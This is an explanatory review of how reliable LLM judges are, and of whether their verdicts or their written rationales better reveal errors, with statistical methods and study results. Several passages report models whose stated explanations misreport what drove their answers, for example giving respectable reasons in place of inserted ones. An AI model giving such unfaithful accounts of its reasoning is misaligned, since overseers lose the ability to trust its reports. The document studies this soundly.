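# Verdicts and written reasoning as signals of whether an LLM's judgment is valid

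## What a model judge writes, and what can be asked of it

A model judge is a large language model that assesses a piece of work, such as an exam answer, a summary, a mathematical proof or a change to a program. It usually returns a verdict and some text that explains it. The verdict is categorical, such as pass or fail, or "A is better than B". Judges make mistakes, and people who rely on them look for signs of a mistake in both the verdict and the explanation. The better guide depends on the judge, the task and the kind of explanation, and so does when the explanation adds something that the verdict lacks.

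The usual name for the practice, LLM-as-a-judge, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which credited such judges with two benefits, scalability and explainability. A verdict alone is enough for scalability, but explainability requires the judge to write an explanation, and not every judge does. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) defines a judge as a function from one or more candidate pieces of work to a result, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five open models each return a single token, A or B. One set of instructions tells the judge to check the facts "internally" before it chooses, so the output contains no record of any checking.

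### One flawed calculation, four judgments

Suppose a pupil has to find the price of an 80-euro coat after a 25 per cent discount and then a further 10 per cent off the reduced price. The pupil adds the percentages, takes off 35 per cent and answers 52 euros. But the second discount applies to the 60 euros left after the first, so the correct price is 54. The work is flawed and a judge should fail it. Four judges might respond like this:

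| Verdict | Text | Is the verdict right? | Are the reasons correct? | Does the text support the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | The 10 per cent comes off 60 euros, which gives 54. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fail | Adding the discounts is fine, but 35 per cent of 80 is 27, so the answer should be 53. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pass | 25 and 10 make 35; 35 per cent of 80 is 28; 80 less 28 is 52. | No | No | Yes |
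| Pass | The 10 per cent should come off 60 euros, giving 54, but the method is clear and 52 is close. | No | Yes, about the error | No |

Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell the two fails apart. This does no harm unless the pupil reads the bad multiplication and concludes that discounts can be added together. Someone who checks only whether the text supports the verdict will catch the pass that mentions 54 euros. They will miss the other pass, because its steps follow from one another and only a reader who knows how successive discounts work will see that the first step is false. A check on whether the reasons themselves are correct would catch that pass, but it would also flag the fail with the bad multiplication, whose verdict is right.

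Real judges produce verdicts like the pass that mentions 54 euros. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, asked six models to settle disputes between a draft and its reviewer. In one scenario, a draft proposes raising a drug dose from 20 to 25 mg and must name the previous dose, so that the patient can return to it if the increase goes badly. That dose is 20 mg, but the patient's form has a field labelled "Previous Dose" that contains 15. When the draft wrongly used the labelled value and the reviewer correctly objected and explained why, the models still rejected the objection in 178 trials. All 178 rationales contained the correct reading, and in 176 the model then rejected it in favour of the label. The reviewer had supplied that reading, so the models only had to repeat it. But even when the reviewer objected without giving a reason,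 544 of 895 wrong verdicts came with a rationale that stated the correct reading. The experiment used only ten base scenarios, and another model classified the rationales, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Researchers have started to treat some of these pairings separately. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) has tests for "right for the right reason", "right for the wrong reason" and "wrong for the wrong reason". *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the rationale only when the verdict is right, which would leave out both passes in the table.

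### Text before the verdict and text after it

"Explanation" can mean a reasoning trace, a rationale written before the verdict or a rationale written after it. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model generates before it answers, often long and often hidden from the user. A rationale is the text the judge gives the reader to support its verdict, and the prompt usually determines whether it comes before or after that verdict. A single output can contain a trace, then a verdict, then a rationale. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared critique-first, verdict-first and verdict-only judges and found that the order affected both the accuracy of the verdicts and how well the critiques matched them.

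The order of the verdict and the rationale matters because these models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. If the model writes "pass" first, the rationale that follows can't have influenced that verdict. It justifies a decision already made, even if it reads like the deliberation that led to it.

Asking a model judge for reasons can change its verdict even when it writes the reasons after the verdict. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate summaries. For coherence, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.34 when it could output only a number, and at 0.56 when it gave the number first and then an explanation. The explanation came too late to affect the rating, but the request for one was already in the prompt, and Chiang and Lee suspect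 that this request steers the model towards ratings that are easier to defend.

Text that comes first can change what follows. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three open reasoning models. They asked the models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without an insertion, the models included the expected item (here Einstein) more than 99 per cent of the time. When the inserted text gave an absurd reason for leaving it out, that rate fell to 26 per cent for one model and about 8 per cent for the other two. Asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 1 to 18 per cent of replies, depending on the model. The other replies gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The models were making lists, not judgments,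 but the results show that earlier text can drive an answer and that a model's later explanation can misreport why it gave that answer.

Reasoning written before an answer may not influence it, though. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and had it answer from what was left. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. When the answer would have been the same anyway, the reasoning is effectively post-hoc, even though it was written first.

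The verdict is sometimes hard to locate in a judge's output. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that in up to 5.5 per cent of comparisons, judges open with one letter but choose the other after reasoning. Software that reads only the opening letter will record the wrong choice in those cases.

A trace and a rationale are also different evidence, even when the same model writes both. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 answers that matched the hint. About 88 per cent of the traces contained words related to the hint, compared with about 33 per cent of the visible answers. Keyword counts are a crude measure because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a text can repeat a hint without relying on it. Still, the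 gap is large, and most users of commercial models can't see the full traces. Ekekezie studied stated rationales partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release only summaries of the traces.

### Faithfulness, and why unfaithful text can still be useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports the process that produced the output. There is no strong reason to expect a model's explanations to be faithful by default. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its prediction, with no access to information about how it produced the prediction.

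Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to one such question, arguing that the first place is in the northern hemisphere and the second in the southern. It often answered no to the reverse question too, arguing that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other. Either argument would pass on a quick reading, but together they suggest that something other than the argument determined the answer. By a deliberately strict criterion, the share of pairs with this kind of inconsistency ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Those models are old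 now, and the low figures offer limited reassurance because a model can answer both questions consistently and still misreport how it reached its answers.

The evidence on judges in particular is thinner. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open models pairs of near-equivalent summaries and varied only the labels saying who wrote them. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. That effect is believable, but its reported size is hard to believe. The reported average change is 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where two unrelated texts should score around 0.5. When the researchers instead padded one summary with redundant text, the same measure gave only 0.14 to 0.18.

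Faithfulness matters less than one might think to someone who wants to know whether a judgment is valid. As *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) observes, studies of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model that produced it, not with the facts. If a judge passes the 52-euro answer because it adds the percentages, and writes that it adds them, its explanation is faithful but its verdict is wrong.

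Text can also predict errors without reporting their cause. A hard case may lead a judge both to a wrong verdict and to a rationale full of "might" and "could". The hedging can be a useful warning even if it doesn't describe anything that happened inside the model. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers do in classroom transcripts and give a short reason for each label. They explicitly treat these reasons as text that may help show whether a label is right, even if the reasons are not faithful.

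### Is the work sound, and is this verdict right?

These two questions are easy to confuse. "Sound" and "flawed" describe the work, measured against a reference standard such as expert opinion, tests or known answers. "Right" and "wrong" describe the verdict, which is right if it agrees with the standard. Both "fail" verdicts in the coat example are right, because the work is flawed.

When there are only two possible verdicts, let V be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, let S be 1 for sound work and 0 for flawed work, and let R be 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then R = 1 exactly when V = S, so any two of these values determine the third. For example, the work is flawed if a pass is wrong and sound if a fail is wrong. If the text beside a verdict suggests an 80 per cent chance that the verdict is right, the work has an 80 per cent chance of being sound when the verdict is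 a pass, but a 20 per cent chance when it is a fail. A reader therefore needs to know the verdict to interpret a hedge, because doubt about the verdict counts against the work after a pass and in its favour after a fail.

With more labels, knowing that one is wrong is less help in finding the right one. Ahtisham and colleagues use six kinds of teaching move plus "none", so ruling out one label still leaves six.

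The prompt asks the judge about the work, and the verdict is its answer. Research on the judge's written reasoning mostly addresses a different question, which is whether the verdict is correct. Ahtisham and colleagues, for instance, train classifiers to predict from the stated reason alone whether a label is correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* addresses the same question for judges that write no text, starting from the probability that the model gave to A or B. Spotting flawed work and spotting wrong verdicts are different tasks, so it would be a mistake to compare the verdict's success at the first with the text's success at the second to decide which is the better signal.

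The consequences of the choice depend on how the judge is used. In grading, people read the written reasoning, and graders can raise the same objection but give different marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a case in which a human examiner and GPT-5.4 Pro both faulted a Thai bar-exam answer for not citing the same decisive provision, but the examiner gave it 1 and the model gave it 5.5. Two other examiners gave it 7 and 8, so the human reference standard was not settled either. In training, the reasoning may go unread. Zhang and colleagues describe a common scheme in which the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight. A critique affects the reward only if it changes one of those marks. In automated review, a wrong pass can have more serious consequences.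 When a coding agent checks its own patch, an example from Mancoridis and Hitzig, a flawed change may go through without any human having looked at it. In data labelling, wrong labels distort every later analysis that uses them. Ahtisham and colleagues used the judge's stated reasons because reading them costs less than giving the judge the same item several times.

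## How to compare the verdict with the reasoning fairly

A fair comparison uses the verdict and the written reasoning to answer the same question about the same items. The procedure has six steps: fix a reference standard, collect sound and flawed work in known proportions, extract the judge's verdicts, turn its reasoning into a score, test that score on items not used to build it, and compare the result with a baseline that uses only the verdict. Mistakes in the last three steps usually make the reasoning look like a better signal than it is.

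### The reference standard and the sample

The reference standard determines which work counts as flawed, so researchers should choose it before they look at the judge's output. Two sets of mathematical proofs with expert labels use different standards. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or builds on one, and a solution as incorrect if any step is. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation. If a judge passes a good proof with one such slip, its verdict is wrong by the first standard but may be right by the second, even though its rationale is the same.

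Expert labelling takes so much work (more than 500 hours for 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*) that many researchers let a program do it instead. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on measuring the uncertainty of generated text. Sixty-one used automated labels, and only 14 of those checked the labels against human judgments. Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven uncertainty signals by AUROC, which is the probability that a signal scores a random right answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). When they replaced human labels with the least accurate automated ones, the best signal often ranked fourth to sixth. Bad labels hurt the informative signals most, so they can hide a real difference between a verdict and a rationale. A labelling model that makes the same mistakes as the judge is worse still, because it will record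 some wrong verdicts as right.

The sample needs enough flawed work to measure false acceptances and enough sound work to measure false rejections. The researcher also has to know how the works were selected and what share of them are flawed, since some measures depend on that share. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a screening model's repeated verdicts disagreed. This makes the test demanding, but a judge's error rate on those proofs is a poor estimate of its error rate on ordinary coursework.

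Sound and flawed works should also not differ in an irrelevant way that reveals which is which. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six test sets for hallucination, meaning fluent but false output. Four put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model under test. A detector that scores equally well on that set may therefore have learned nothing about hallucination.

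### Extracting the verdict

A judge's output is text, and a program usually has to find the verdict in it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used a model judge to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions after a user had challenged them. The judge could return CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of the other two. It also scored the small model at 100 per cent accuracy before any challenge. Both results had to be wrong, because Aamir and Bin Adil had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer.

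The fault was in the parser, which looked for the letters CORRECT first and so read every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The fix was to match whole words and test for INCORRECT first. A count of the verdicts and some idea of what it should be were enough to find the bug without labelled data.

This bug would lower the judge's score and also distort a comparison of verdicts with reasoning. Whenever the judge correctly failed flawed work, the data would show a pass beside a rationale full of objections. A text signal would then seem very good at finding wrong verdicts, when it was actually finding the parser's mistakes.

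Leaving unreadable verdicts out of the calculation would reward a judge that fails to answer the hard cases. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, keeps these verdicts in the denominator and gives them no credit. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, could not parse about 24 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from free text, and switched to a structured format whose verdict field accepts only A, B or tie.

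Researchers also need a rule for outputs with more than one candidate verdict. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) takes the last match of a given kind, on the grounds that a model's final statement is its settled answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) counts ambiguous or conflicting verdicts as invalid and never infers a verdict from free text. *PRIMEAPE*'s stricter rule suits this comparison better because a verdict inferred from the rationale already contains some of the rationale's information.

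*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) shows how much the method of extracting a model's answer can matter. Models looked for security flaws in pairs of code samples, and each pair had only one vulnerable sample. One modified model wrote "vulnerable" for both samples in 99 per cent of pairs, so its verdict lines got only 0.6 per cent of pairs right. When other models read its full analyses and decided which verdict each supported, the figure rose to between 16 and 18 per cent. The analyses evidently contained information that the verdict lines lacked. If the researchers had used only the second method, they would have credited that information to the verdict. For most models, the analysis and the verdict line agreed, so the method hardly mattered.

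The verdict and the written reasoning should also come from the same run. Ayyagari repeated each judgment ten times at temperature zero, which is supposed to make output repeatable. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 per cent. A rationale from one run may therefore support a verdict that was reversed in the next run.

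### Measuring the verdict

Take an invented judge that assesses 1,000 works, of which 500 are sound. It passes 400 of the sound works and 150 of the flawed ones. Call the sound works it passes a (400), the flawed works it passes b (150), the sound works it fails c (100) and the flawed works it fails d (350). The usual measures are as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of correct acceptance (true positive rate, TPR) | a / (a + c) | 400 / 500 = 80% |
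| Rate of correct rejection (true negative rate, TNR) | d / (b + d) | 350 / 500 = 70% |
| Predictive value of a pass | a / (a + b) | 400 / 550 = 73% |
| Predictive value of a fail | d / (c + d) | 350 / 450 = 78% |
| Accuracy | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 750 / 1,000 = 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 75% |
| Balanced F1 | 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) | 75% |

The first two rates describe the judge. The predictive values describe what a reader can conclude from a verdict, and they depend on the sample as well. If p is the share of sound work, the predictive value of a pass is

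TPR × p / (TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)).

Suppose the same judge, with the same two rates, assesses 1,000 works, of which 900 are sound. It passes 720 sound works and 30 flawed ones, so 96 per cent of its passes are correct. But it also fails 180 sound works and 70 flawed ones, so only 28 per cent of its fails are now correct.

Accuracy has the same weakness. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3 per cent were violations. The first judge detected 76 per cent of the violations and correctly cleared 85 per cent of the other responses. The second detected 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. The second has the higher accuracy, 90 per cent against 85, mainly because most of the responses were harmless. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81 per cent against 75. Collot and colleagues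 recommend balanced accuracy for comparing how often different models misbehave. Someone with a strong need to avoid false alarms might still prefer the second judge.

Balanced F1 penalises lopsided judges more than balanced accuracy does. A judge that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent but a balanced F1 of zero. On the individual proof steps in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56 per cent and a balanced F1 of 25 per cent. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. The ordinary F1 score instead combines the rate of correct acceptance with the predictive value of a pass, and leaves out how many flawed works the judge correctly rejects.

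### Scoring the text

To compare the text with the verdict, a researcher has to turn the text into a number. The number can be a count of hedging words, the output of a trained classifier or a rating from a second model. The simplest score is a yes-or-no flag.

Suppose a text signal flags 60 per cent of the invented judge's wrong verdicts and 20 per cent of its right ones. The evenly split sample has 250 wrong verdicts and 750 right ones, so the signal flags 150 of each. Half of the 300 flagged verdicts are therefore wrong. Of the 700 unflagged verdicts, 600 (86 per cent) are right.

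The flags are useful for deciding which judgments to review, but not for correcting verdicts automatically. Checking the 300 flagged judgments would find 150 errors, while checking 300 at random would find only about 75. Flipping every flagged verdict would correct 150 and make another 150 wrong, leaving the number of correct verdicts at 750. Flipping helps only when more than half of the flipped verdicts are wrong. More than half of the flagged passes could still be wrong, so it is worth counting flagged passes and flagged fails separately.

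AUROC summarises how well a score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones without choosing a cut-off. If s is the score, with higher values meaning that the verdict is more likely to be right, then

AUROC = P(s of a right verdict > s of a wrong verdict) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

The AUROC of a flag is the average of the share of wrong verdicts it flags and the share of right verdicts it leaves alone. In this example, it is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2, or 0.70. Flipping the flagged verdicts gains nothing here, even though an AUROC of 0.70 can sound close to good enough for automatic correction.

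### Testing on new items

A score fitted to a set of judgments will look good on those judgments. Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would give in to a user's challenge. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.81 on the pilot data used to fit it, but only 0.53 when they held out whole questions and tested on those.

Holding out whole questions matters because several responses to one question are near-duplicates, so a random split puts almost the same item in both the training and test sets. The classroom study by Ahtisham and colleagues may have this problem. They split 30,300 annotations at random, preserving only the proportion of correct labels. Four models had labelled the same transcripts, so reasons given for the same remark could end up in both sets. How much this raised their results is unknown.

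Even with a clean split, a text score may be measuring how hard the item is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives each attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.50 because every attempt gets the same score.

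Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems.

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In most datasets λ is tiny, and with one attempt per problem it is zero, so the pooled figure depends almost entirely on comparisons between different problems. Bulut found that a difficulty measure that ignored the reasoning trace predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 outputs from DeepSeek-R1. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one measure of a model's certainty about its tokens had an AUROC of 0.799 overall but 0.583 when comparing answers to the same question.

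These studies concern models solving problems, but a judge's rationale can reveal difficulty in the same way. If it mentions a subtle limit argument, a classifier may learn that judges do badly on proofs of that type. That helps in choosing what to review, but it doesn't show that the reasoning contains information about this particular judgment. To test this, a researcher can train a second classifier on the work alone, or have the judge assess each work several times and compare its right and wrong verdicts on the same work.

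### A baseline that sees only the verdict

Whether a verdict is a pass or a fail gives some evidence about whether it is right. In the evenly split sample, 78 per cent of fails are right, compared with 73 per cent of passes. But ranking every fail above every pass gives an AUROC of only 0.53, so the text signal's 0.70 is a real improvement on the verdict alone.

In the sample with 900 sound works, 96 per cent of passes are right but only 28 per cent of fails are. Ranking passes above fails now gives an AUROC of 0.88. If the text signal still flags 60 per cent of wrong verdicts and 20 per cent of right ones, its AUROC stays at 0.70, well below that of the verdict alone. But a text classifier that had learned only to recognise rationales for a fail would also score 0.88. Without the verdict-only baseline, a researcher could easily present that score as proof that the reasoning predicts errors.

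Rationales reveal the verdict, often completely. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a rationale and then a verdict on whether a text was written by a person or by AI. They gave the rationales alone to a separate text encoder with a simple classifier on top, which predicted the verdict correctly 99.97 per cent of the time. With the words "AI" and "human" removed from the rationales, it was still correct 99.82 per cent of the time. Masking the label words does not solve the problem, because phrases such as "polished yet generic" are enough to identify the verdict.

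Su and colleagues reasonably cite this result as evidence that the rationales are aligned with the verdicts, but it does not show that the rationales help to identify wrong verdicts. When the verdict was wrong and label words were masked, the classifier still recovered the verdict 97.8 per cent of the time. Even if the rationale really pointed the other way in every remaining case, checking for such mismatches would catch only about 2 per cent of the errors.

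*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) had three models answer multiple-choice questions after seeing only the answer options. From their reasoning alone, GPT-5 could identify the option they had chosen with over 90 per cent accuracy, but it could not tell which reasoning had led to a right answer. The setting is artificial, since without the question the reasoning may contain little to check.

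Researchers who evaluate explanations call this problem label leakage. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring only the new information that a rationale adds to the input and the label. *RORA* (2024) is also designed to discount the part of a rationale that leaks the label, because a bad rationale can score highly by restating the label. For a judge with two verdicts, a simple check is to calculate the text score's AUROC separately among the passes and among the fails. A score that depends only on the verdict has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in both groups, so anything reliably higher comes from something else in the text.

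With more than two labels, the rationale can also reveal which label the judge assigned. Suppose a judge assigns two labels 100 times each and is right 90 times with the first and 50 times with the second. A classifier that uses the rationale only to infer the label will predict whether the judge is right with an AUROC of 0.74. In the classroom study, words such as "verbatim" are typical of rationales for the label "restating", and how well the classifiers detected errors varied greatly between labels. Ahtisham and colleagues do not report a baseline that uses only the label, so their overall result may partly reflect which labels the models tend to get wrong. They did train separate classifiers for each label, which removes this shortcut.

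The baseline also needs the same training as the text score. A classifier trained on hundreds or thousands of verdicts marked right or wrong learns how often the judge errs and on what. A raw verdict, or a probability straight from the judge, doesn't use that information. In the hallucination tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, two trained detectors reached about 0.91 on a dataset where every method that used no labels stayed near chance. Some of that gap may come from the labels rather than the type of signal. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, notes that more supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector less portable, and recommends that researchers report where the supervision came from.

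A fair comparison trains the same kind of classifier on the same items three times, using the verdict alone, the text alone, and both together. The verdict-only version should include the judge's probability for its verdict, if available. The improvement from the first version to the third on held-out items measures what the text adds. A fourth version that uses only the text's length is also worth training, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length-based baselines could match much more elaborate hallucination detectors.

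## How well the verdict alone separates sound work from flawed work

How reliable a verdict is on its own depends on what the judge has to decide. The best models of spring 2026 came close to human annotators at judging whether a long piece of work met one specific requirement. But nearly all the leading models of that summer did no better than chance at judging which of two research proposals an expert would prefer.

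### Checking one requirement at a time

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on the output of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Each judge saw one piece of work and one requirement, and had to decide whether the work met it. Of the 2,458 cases, 1,615 concerned research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, and 843 concerned records of coding agents at work, averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90 per cent of them. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Some of the balanced accuracies were:

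| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

These are good scores, but wrong fails can still outnumber correct ones when most of the work is sound. If an agent meets 900 of 1,000 requirements, a judge that correctly classifies 89 per cent of both the met and the missed requirements will correctly fail 89 and wrongly fail 99.

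Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of mistake. In some, the judge falsely accepted work because it treated partial fulfilment as complete. In others, it falsely rejected work because it invented a requirement, such as particular wording or an explanation.

A judge can pass flawed work by checking something close to the requirement instead of the requirement itself. In one example, condensed from a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. It was required not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, so it failed by citing the rule. The judge passed it because it had kept the key secret.

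Models with similar scores made different mistakes. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and accepted near-matches, while Opus stayed strict about facts and formatting. A fail from GPT-5.4 is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in code than its overall score suggests, but this may not hold for its fails on reports.

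The judge's instructions also affect its score. A prompt that required explicit and complete fulfilment raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The comparison used only a fifth of the cases, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but a prompt that corrects one judge's leniency can make another judge worse.

### Choosing between research proposals

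No test can show which of two untried research proposals is better, so the reference standard has to be expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

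Scores from other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time at its highest effort setting. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing would produce. They include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other kinds of task.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the best of 19 models guessing at random could easily get close to 60 per cent. But Fable 5's result probably wasn't just luck, because its accuracy rose from 48 per cent at low effort to 60 at maximum effort, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time.

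The human figure of 77 per cent also covers only pairs chosen because someone had a clear preference. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. They also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to assess three proposals for each of five prompts, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A wrong verdict here is a failure to predict one researcher's quick but confident preference, which is quite different from a failure to recognise good research.

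### What else verdicts respond to

Some of the models' failures on *TASTE* can be traced to their focus on how well each proposal answered its prompt, which described a research problem. The scoring guide, which the models also saw, told raters not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same prompt, in 42 per cent of cases the models' short justifications suggested that the prompt had driven their choice. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them.

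Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points, enough to reverse a fairly clear preference. The benchmark averages over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for the first or second position, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst.

Even in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, an LLM judge's verdict can often be predicted from the style of the answers. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed LLM judges two worked answers to a problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. They predicted 70 to 75 per cent of the judges' decisions from simple features of style, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, without checking the mathematics. They conclude that the judges decided largely independently of the reasoning.

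The prediction result does not fully support that conclusion. Stronger models have a recognisable style and are also right more often, so even a judge that checked every line would make decisions that correlate with style. Cases where the weaker of two models is right and the stronger one is wrong are a better test. The judges' accuracy in these cases was often below 20 per cent, while it sometimes approached 100 per cent when the stronger model was right. Perhaps the stronger models' polished writing misled the judges, or perhaps the judges would have made the same mathematical mistakes themselves. The judges were open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 70B, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

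A verdict can also change depending on what else the judge has to check. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 exchanges between a user and an AI model, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges were asked about each rule separately and then about all 57 together. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violations when it saw all 57 rules.

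If breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole set, a judge's verdict on the set should equal the highest of its verdicts on the separate rules, where a violation scores 1, unsure scores ½ and no violation scores 0. Any other result is inconsistent. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the exchanges when given two rules, and on 40 to 80 per cent when given all 57.

The judges read individual rules differently when they considered the whole set. They were not simply losing track of their own findings, because when they had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others in the same response. In an example on the project's website, Liao and colleagues show GPT-OSS-120B assessing advice that told a "buzzed" passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. Given only the rule against illicit behaviour,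 it reasoned that the advice could encourage something illegal. Given the whole set, it described the same advice as "encouraging safe behavior".

Almost all the statistically significant changes were towards leniency. Some of the largest were on matters of style, such as whether a reply was warm or concise, where leniency does little harm. But all six judges also became less likely to find violations of a rule against pursuing objectives other than the ones given. Making the judge go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Retraining a judge and rewriting the rules both helped.

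Inconsistency grows partly because checking more rules separately gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly finds a violation 2 per cent of the time, independently for each rule, it will raise at least one false alarm on 4 per cent of harmless exchanges with two rules and on 68 per cent with 57. This can't explain why the verdicts on individual rules shifted, but it means the combined verdict may be better in some cases. Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts against.

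Peng and colleagues had human labels, and their results suggest that checking requirements together can make verdicts less accurate. On the coding records, every judge they tested this way was less accurate when checking four or five requirements in one call, often by more than 10 points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. For long and complicated work, it is therefore safer to ask about one requirement at a time and track the total number of false alarms.

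### Turning a verdict into a score

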